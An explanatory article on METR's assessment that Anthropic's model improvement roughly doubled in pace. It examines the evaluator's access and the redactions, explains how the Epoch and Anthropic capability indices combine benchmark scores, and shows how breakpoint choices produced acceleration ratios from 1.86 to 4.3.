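# How METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement

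## METR, Anthropic and the terms of the assessment

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. It began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Its stated purpose is to inform the public about these models, and it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the following sections examine. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear statement and a result that someone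 can grade, such as fixing a bug in a program so that it passes a set of checks.

Researchers usually track such progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of five hundred programming problems, each with an automatic check. The share of problems that each model solves shows which model is better at that kind of problem, and repeating the test on every new model gives a rate of improvement. METR's published case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

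An AI company's rate of improvement matters to more than its investors and rivals because AI companies now use their models to write code and help with experiments. A better model can therefore speed up the development of its successor, which may then help even more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. However, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in this project and did not see the unredacted report.) Anthropic treats a doubled pace as a warning sign in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which capabilities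 or events trigger which safety measures.

A company can speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, so a faster rate alone does not show that the loop is running. Telling these causes apart requires information that AI companies normally keep private.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news summary of the report, states that their time added up to about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly half a year of work for one person. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure model usage, and used most of them to analyze the data.

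According to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic also supplied figures for training compute (the amount of computation spent on training) in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased internal models, its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Bot Mutiny adds headcount and AI usage to the list, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds employee surveys.

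Among the information Anthropic gave METR, the date when a model became available to most employees was especially useful. For a model the company never released, this date replaces the launch date and puts the model on the same timeline as the public ones. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that anyone who follows only launches will miss a model that is already in use inside the company, perhaps to develop its successor.

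METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. Anthropic therefore supplied the scores for the newest models in the analysis, and METR had no runs of its own to check them against. This seems acceptable for a study of trends over two and a half years, because a steady bias in the testing would largely cancel out. The lack of independent scores would matter more if Anthropic had changed how it tests models during that period.

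The company also kept some control over the scope. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, which does not directly affect the speed-up.

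METR's independence under such conditions was in dispute before the report came out. In September, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it is socially too close to the people it evaluates. On the last point, Gyges could quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. In the November assessment, METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

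METR's record gives some reason to think that it does not simply accept what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. Mowshowitz also says that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that it was looking for a dramatic number. None of this answers Gyges's point about authority, because METR could look only at what Anthropic agreed to show it, and only for as long as Anthropic allowed.

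### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose any removals and to state whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. These terms were better for METR than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review, which came out on 20 October. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

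In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions", as METR wrote at the top of the report. A table there shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computation), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

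METR quoted Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended them on X, according to an Associated Press (AP) report relayed by Brinsa. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason, and wrote that readers now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

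The rationale makes some sense. If the missing pages describe which methods produced the gains, publishing them could help competitors make similar gains sooner, and a report prompted by worry about the pace of AI would have increased that pace. But the rationale fits poorly with what Anthropic had promised three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access to the company. It explained that some information was too sensitive to publish, so outside evaluators would see it and then share both evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. In this first large test, the public received the conclusions without most of the best evidence.

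The loss is serious because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. If the hidden material had clearly supported one conclusion, a trustworthy reviewer's account would have been nearly as good as the documents. Because it was ambiguous, a second group of competent readers might have reached a different conclusion, but for now there is no second group to review it. Cotra had made the general complaint in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgment.

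Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same heading, that material unsuitable for publication could still be shown to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems right, because the danger White cited was that the information could speed up other AI developers, and a parliamentary committee is not one of them. Anthropic could still answer that every additional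 reader makes a leak more likely, but White's letter did not discuss confidential disclosure.

### Three statements in one headline

METR made three separate statements in its report. They rest on different kinds of evidence, and the public can see more of that evidence for some than for others. Much of the coverage reduced them to a single claim that Anthropic is now moving twice as fast because of AI.

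In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got the ratio by comparing the slopes of the trend before and after that date. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

"About twice" is METR's overall judgment of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks. It is based on the index result, interviews and internal data, including the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most but not all of the team held this view, and METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. This range expresses the team's doubt after weighing mixed evidence and did not come from a formula. Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval, which wrongly suggests a statistical result.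 The overall judgment is also separate from the index result of 1.9, although the two figures are close enough that one can look like a rounding of the other. If a critic brought the index result down to 1.4, that would weaken METR's overall judgment without refuting it, because part of its support is material the critic has not seen.

The third statement is METR's guess that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, a judgment it calls substantially uncertain. The percentage applies to the increase in speed, not to Anthropic's progress as a whole. If the pace has doubled and the contributions simply add up, 80% of the increase is 40% of the company's current progress. The guess is also specific to October 2026, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's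 reasons for this attribution, so readers have to take the most on trust here.

Summaries of the finding also tend to change the baseline period. AP (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. But the faster period had already begun by November 2025, a year before the report, and METR did not claim that the pace had doubled since then. Cotra gives the comparison period as the twelve months before October 2025, whereas METR used the nineteen months from March 2024. The choice of period matters because an unusually slow baseline would make whatever followed look fast, and METR lists a slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

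## How benchmark scores become one capability number

METR's figure of 1.9 depends on a scale that can meaningfully compare a model from early 2024 with one from autumn 2026, and no single benchmark can do that. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index that Anthropic adapted, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that their scores no longer show which is better.

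Two mathematics tests in Epoch's data show how briefly a benchmark stays useful. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a hard American high-school competition. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on Mock AIME. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 7% on Mock AIME in June 2024, but GPT-5 reached 87% in August 2025, or 91% with more reasoning effort. Progress would have seemed almost to stop in 2023 to someone who followed only GSM8K, and to start in 2024 and end about a year later to someone who followed only Mock AIME.

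Switching to a harder test when models near the maximum score on the old one does not solve the problem, because 92% on one test and 7% on another have no common unit. Most models also haven't taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of the cells were empty. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper, and Google DeepMind funded the research. Their method underlies the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to which Anthropic added its own benchmarks and models to make AECI.

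### One curve for every benchmark

The idea comes from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. In the ECI, the models are the test-takers, and each benchmark is treated as a single question.

Every model has one number, its capability C. Every benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its steepness α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

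score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The larger α is, the faster the score climbs around that point as capability increases.

Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.15:

| Model's capability | Expected score | Odds of a right answer | Gain in score from one more index point |
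|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 9.5% | 1 to 9.5 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 150 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3.7 percentage points |
| 165 | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 180 | 98.9% | 90 to 1 | 0.15 percentage points |
| 195 | 99.9% | 854 to 1 | 0.02 percentage points |

The models at 180 and 195 differ in score by only one percentage point, although they are as far apart in capability as the models at 150 and 165. Estimating capability from a score is therefore unreliable near the top of the curve. On a benchmark with 200 questions, for example, solving 101 instead of 100 raises a model's estimated capability by 0.13 index points, while solving 199 instead of 198 raises it by almost five. A model that solves all 200 has no finite value, because the curve never quite reaches 100%. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve, where a weak model and a much weaker one both score about zero.

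Mistakes in the test make this worse. If four of the 200 questions have wrong official answers, a flawless model scores 98%, and the formula places it at 176 no matter how capable it is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that high error rates in some of their benchmarks limit the best possible score.

Benchmarks differ widely in steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, has a steepness of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steepness of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. The more similar a benchmark's tasks are in difficulty, the steeper it is, because a model that can do one can soon do most of them.

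A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only for a short time. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. At that pace, the best models cross ARC-AGI's useful range in about eleven months and WeirdML's in two and a half years, which fits the general finding that this takes one to three years.

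### Estimating everything at once

The only data are the scores, and the program has to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness from them together. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, it starts by giving every model and every benchmark the same values. It then predicts all 1,324 scores, compares them with the real ones, and keeps adjusting these estimates until the squared errors are as small as it can make them. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

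This method works only if enough models have taken more than one test. For example, an old model might score 80% on an easy test and a new model 50% on a hard one, with neither taking the other's test. We can't tell from those two scores alone which model is better, because we don't know how much harder the hard test is. We can work that out from a third model that took both. If it scored 95% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, and both tests have a steepness of 0.15, then its capability is about 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 9 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 29 points harder. The old model is 9 points above the easy test and the new model is level with the hard one, so the new model is ahead by about 20 points.

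In that example, the comparison between the old and new models depends entirely on a third model. If the third model had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the gap between the other two would have grown by more than three points. With dozens of linking models, one unusual score matters much less, which is why Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed that rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models received implausible ones. The current index is stricter, because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range where a score is informative. Epoch also keeps a qualifying model's scores outside that range.

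The calculation doesn't use release dates, company names or training compute. This matters for METR's use of the method because, if capability rises over time in a nearly straight line or the line bends, the pattern doesn't come from an assumption about time, though it could still come from other assumptions.

Unlike ordinary item response theory, the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than the result on every question. Ho and colleagues made this choice because developers often publish only the average. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make its questions count twice without adding any evidence. The choice of benchmarks therefore acts as a weighting, and they think their own collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

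### Why the scale needs two anchors

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the steepness. The predicted scores don't change if you add ten points to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every steepness. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a point is, so someone has to choose both. Temperature scales require the same choice, and the Celsius scale was traditionally defined by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100.

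Ho and colleagues made the choice with a single benchmark, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For the public index, Epoch uses two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That 20-point gap was 0.84 in the paper's units.

If Epoch had put GPT-5 at 170, every yearly gain would have looked twice as large, but the ratio between the gains in two periods would have been the same. Epoch AI writes in its FAQ that the absolute slope of an ECI trend means nothing, while a relative change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. METR's 1.9 is a relative change, so the arbitrary anchors do not affect it. Wrong difficulty estimates could affect it, because they can stretch only one part of the scale.

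### The size of the index and its margins of error

Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Epoch's data of 1 September contain 230 models, all from 2023 or later. The highest score so far is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this beat the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The September data include 90% intervals. Claude Fable 5, the top model in that set, scored 162.5 points, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with a much narrower interval of 148.6 to 150.8. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small open model from April 2023, scored 54, with a much wider interval of 33 to 72.

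Part of this pattern comes from the anchors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because Epoch fixes their values by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. GPT-5.1 is closely related to GPT-5 and scores close to it. A model at 162 scores well above both anchors, so any error in the measured distance between them carries over to its score in proportion. Such an error would shift all the recent models together, so it is misleading to compare two of them by whether their intervals overlap.

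The margin of error for a frontier model is about three points either way, which equals two or three months of progress at 14 points a year. A single launch is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. A line fitted through many models is much better evidence, because errors specific to each model partly cancel out.

Epoch obtained the September intervals by resampling its data and repeating the fit 500 times. In November it switched to a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a broad range of possible values and weighs them by how well they predict the actual scores. The new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified margins and to compare models directly. Epoch can now estimate, for example, a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more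 capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

Scores can also change when the method doesn't, because the program fits all the data together and a new benchmark result for one model can slightly alter the scores of others. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in an earlier Epoch analysis and 169 in the November newsletter. Analysts who compare scores over time should take them all from the same fit.

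### What a point means

A value of 160 has meaning only when someone compares it with another model's value or uses the formula to convert it into an expected score on a particular test.

The scale is linear in the sense that, on a given benchmark, equal gains in score multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. In the table above, every 15 points multiply the odds on the invented benchmark by 9.5, whether a model starts at 135 or at 180. On a steeper benchmark the factor is larger but still constant along the scale. This is why a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory, as Epoch writes, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

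Equal gains in odds need not be equally useful. On the invented benchmark, a model at 150 makes 50 mistakes in 100 tasks, a model at 165 makes about 10, and a model at 180 makes about one. Both steps are 15 points on the index. For a company where a person checks every answer, the step from 50 mistakes to 10 probably saves the most work. A company that wants to do without the checker may get little from that step and a great deal from the step from 10 to one.

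A steady rise in the ECI would correspond to an accelerating rise in the length of tasks models can complete. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found a similar relation in their own data, with capability explaining about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then mean four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long. For a model with a two-hour time horizon, five more points would add two hours, and the next five would add four.

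If the relation still holds, a company whose ECI slope has doubled will see its time horizon double twice as often. Over a year or two, that is a far bigger change than adding twice as many hours of task length per year. However, Epoch described the relation only as it stood at launch, in 2025, and more recent models may not follow it.

Some critics object that the equal intervals are an artefact of the statistical model. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Both are 15 points because the statistician decides they are, and the essay argues that modelling assumptions fix the ECI's intervals in the same way. The objection seems right, though the index is still useful because a model with more points does better on most tests. However, "1.9 times as fast" is a claim about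 distances between scores, which depend much more on the assumptions than rankings do.

A single capability number also hides differences in what models are good at. Lee calculated separate values by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At that time, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Claude models have been relatively strong at programming for some time. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. An index with more programming tests would place Anthropic's models higher.

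Epoch AI defends using a single number because benchmarks mostly agree. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order). For tests from different subject areas, the median was 0.68. That is strong enough to justify an average, though a company can still gain points by improving in one area. The average also measures only performance on tests, which may not carry over to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

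The way someone runs a test also affects the index. In an earlier version of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the Mock AIME problems without extended reasoning and 78% with a generous allowance for it. This change in setting raised the model's index value from 138.1 to 142.5, which equals about a third of a year's progress at the recent pace.

### How assumptions about difficulty stretch the top of the scale

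The strongest models get their positions mainly from the hardest benchmarks, whose difficulty is least certain. Most models score near zero on a new test, and such scores contain little information. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.15, the difference between scores of 1% and 0.2% corresponds to eleven index points, but it may result from one or two lucky guesses. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests somewhat for this reason.

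Such an error also misplaces the models that took the test. Suppose the program puts a new test at 170, and a new model solves half of it. That result is evidence for placing the model at 170. If later scores show that the test belongs at 163, the model's position also falls, and the line through the latest models becomes flatter. Older models hardly move, because their positions depend on tests that many other models have taken. Such an error would therefore change the later of METR's two slopes much more than the earlier one.

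The S-shape is also a choice. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve. On the invented benchmark, the logistic curve puts a model that scores 99% about 16 points above one that scores 90%. A straight line with the same steepness in the middle would put them 2.4 points apart. In practice, the models' results on harder tests bring the two estimates closer together, but this helps least when most of the available tests are too easy for the models.

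Perfect scores require a similar decision because the curve never reaches 100%. Epoch treats 100% as 99.9%. On the invented benchmark, this would put a model at 196, while treating the score as 99% would put it at 181. In November, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this convention also affects the published index.

The overall pace seems fairly robust to the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. Across these fits, the yearly gain of the best models had a median of 0.54 of the paper's units, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also changed little. But these checks concern the average pace over several years. A ratio between two periods is less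 robust, because the later period is short and lies at the end of the scale where the difficulty estimates are poorest.

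## How Anthropic built its own index and first used it to look for acceleration

Anthropic had been using AECI to track how fast its models were improving for seven months when METR published its assessment. It introduced the index on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is mostly test results and risk assessments, but a few pages are about whether Anthropic's models as a whole had begun to improve faster. A day after publication, Anthropic changed the naming in those pages to keep readers from confusing its index with Epoch's public one.

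### Two sets of tests on one scale

Anthropic copied Epoch's program and gave it a much larger table of scores, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The program fitted all the scores together so that public and internal tests would share one scale of difficulty. It treated the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two separate models, and Anthropic used only the highest-scoring version of each model for its trend.

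These proportions leave large parts of the table empty. Other companies' models have results mainly on the public tests, while the results on internal tests come mainly from Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that few models and tests connect the two sets of results. With so few links, one unusual score can shift one set relative to the other by several points.

If a bad link moved all the internal tests up or down by the same amount, the trend among Claude models would not change. Stretching the scale unevenly would be worse, because it could distort the trend. For example, if the shared tests are mostly old ones on which recent Claude models get nearly full marks, they would fix the positions of the 2024 models fairly well but those of the 2026 models hardly at all. The internal tests alone would then determine how far apart the recent models are.

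An AECI score of 160 is therefore not the same as a public ECI score of 160, although scores on the two indices can be close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch's September data, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 161.3 in Anthropic's June data. The trends agree less well. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders estimated Mythos Preview to be on trend in the public index, whereas on AECI it was far above Anthropic's earlier trend line. Anthropic's internal tests may capture gains that public tests miss, or they may favor the skills that Anthropic trains for. Epoch's trend line also follows the best models from all companies, while Anthropic's follows only Claude models.

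### Too few hard tests

Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's table were too easy for Mythos Preview, the newest model. The curve is nearly flat close to full marks, so the model's scores on these benchmarks barely helped to place it on the scale, and more easy benchmarks would hardly have changed that. Its place on the scale depends largely on the few hard benchmarks, so any error in those has a large effect.

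Anthropic calculated 95% intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. If a score depends on five hard tests, a typical refit leaves one of them out, and the score changes. The interval is therefore wide for the newest model and narrow for older ones.

Even so, the intervals are probably too narrow. Any two of the random selections share most of their tests, so their results vary less than results from fresh sets of tests would. For a simple average, results from random 80% selections vary half as much as results from new sets of the original size. AECI is more complicated than an average, but something similar should apply unless Anthropic corrected for it. The method also can't detect a bias that most of the internal tests share.

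### What outsiders cannot check

As Anthropic points out, anyone can reproduce the method with public scores, but outsiders can't reproduce AECI itself because most of the tests are private. The Mythos Preview card shows a handful of benchmarks on a chart for illustration, but it doesn't list all the internal tests or include a table of their estimated difficulty and steepness.

The choice of tests determines how much each skill counts in the index. If Anthropic measures one skill with thirty tests and another with two, the first counts for far more.

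Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and wrote that another reasonable selection could emphasize or de-emphasize Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the tests it regularly tracks, and conceded that this is also a selection. A company has good reason to track the skills it is trying to improve, so its models may well improve faster on those tests than on others. If that was equally true in 2024, the effect cancels out when one slope is divided by the other. But if Anthropic had recently added many tests in areas where it was then making fast progress, the ratio would be inflated. An advantage of private tests is that their questions are much less likely to have leaked into the training data.

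Each score is also based on fewer benchmarks than the phrase "hundreds of benchmarks" suggests. Anthropic used 25 for launches before Claude Opus 4.8 in May, 11 for Opus 4.8, and between 40 and 97 for later models. It calculated the AECI value of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, from 46 benchmarks, although the model's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR received scores on 212 for it and other Claude models.

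At first, Anthropic published the scores only in a chart, so a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. When the Opus 4.8 card came out, the consultant found that all the values had shifted slightly, apparently because of the smaller set of tests. The consultant therefore had to work out the relation between AECI and the time horizon again, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

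### How one model produced ratios from 1.86 to 4.3

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its models' scores against time, including only models that beat all earlier Claude models. It then fitted one straight line up to a breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The third ratio lies between these two. The range comes entirely from the choice of breakpoint, so it is not a margin of error. The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference is in the later one.

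A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave the old trend as 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. At the old pace, Anthropic would have gained 2.3 points in the 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If every model through Opus 4.6 had been exactly on the trend line, the actual gain would have been 2.3 plus 5.8, or 8.1 points, which is 3.6 times as much.

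Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. At the old pace, the gain over that time would have been 5.0 points. The extra 5.8 points bring it to 10.8, or 2.2 times as much. The best-fitting line gives a ratio of 1.9 because it is also fitted to Opus 4.6, which is still on the old trend, and this makes it a little flatter. The ratios of 3.6 and 1.9 come from the same 5.8-point jump, spread over two months for the first and more than four for the second.

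The ratio is very sensitive to the launch date because the periods are so short. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6. The date is also somewhat arbitrary, because the company had been using an early version internally since 24 February.

The uncertainty in the score matters about as much. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an interval from 2.7 points below its estimate to 3.9 points above it. In the simplified calculation, a score at the bottom of that interval would lower the two ratios from 3.6 and 1.9 to 2.4 and 1.5, and a score at the top would raise them to 5.3 and 2.5. If the intervals are half as wide as they should be, the lower margin should be 5.4 points, which is nearly the whole distance between Mythos Preview and the old trend.

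Anthropic acknowledged that its trend had few data points, but argued that the trend had been steady enough for a meaningful departure to show. This is a reasonable argument for being able to detect a departure, but it doesn't help much in estimating the new slope, which depends on two or three models.

An analyst can also use the data to choose the breakpoint. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses a statistical criterion to choose between a single straight line and a line with one bend. The criterion penalizes extra complexity, so it selects the bend only if the fit improves enough. With this method, Anthropic would not have had to choose between three breakpoints, but with only one model above the old trend, the method could not have made the later slope much more certain.

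Counting only record-breaking models has its own drawback. It favors models whose scores are too high because of luck or an odd mix of tests, and later models that fall short of an inflated score drop out of the trend. Opus 4.7 dropped out because it fell short of the record. It was only 1.0 point above the old line, which is less than a month of progress at the old pace, while Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. The rule is still defensible, because Anthropic wanted to know how fast its best model was improving, but it meant that the first new model after the jump, which was on the old trend, had no effect on the ratio.

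The earlier slope also changed between cards. The line through Opus 4.6 rose by 15.7 points a year in the first card and by 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. The cause may be changes to the data or the difference between fitting one line and fitting two. If the later slope had stayed at 28.8, the lower earlier slope would have raised the ratio from 1.86 to 2.1.

Anthropic made two further checks. In the first, it removed groups of benchmarks and models, and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. A few pages later, however, it wrote that the degree of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the line always bent upward but by very different amounts. In the second check, Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when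 it was new. This is a good test because the newest model's score always depends on the fewest hard benchmarks. Anthropic did not publish the results of this second check in the card.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upward before Mythos Preview. It denied that AI had doubled its pace, for four reasons.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances behind the model, who confirmed that they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research details were sensitive. The second reason was that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the slope could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up the work.

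Anthropic had also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computation to test ideas at scale, and the company calculated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. METR later suspected that the staff's estimates were too high.

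Finally, Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than first reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

The second reason led to a prediction Anthropic could test. If Mythos Preview was speeding up research, its successors should score further and further above the old trend.

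### A jump or a steeper line

The cards of the following months gave these values:

| Month (2026) | New model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | 11 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

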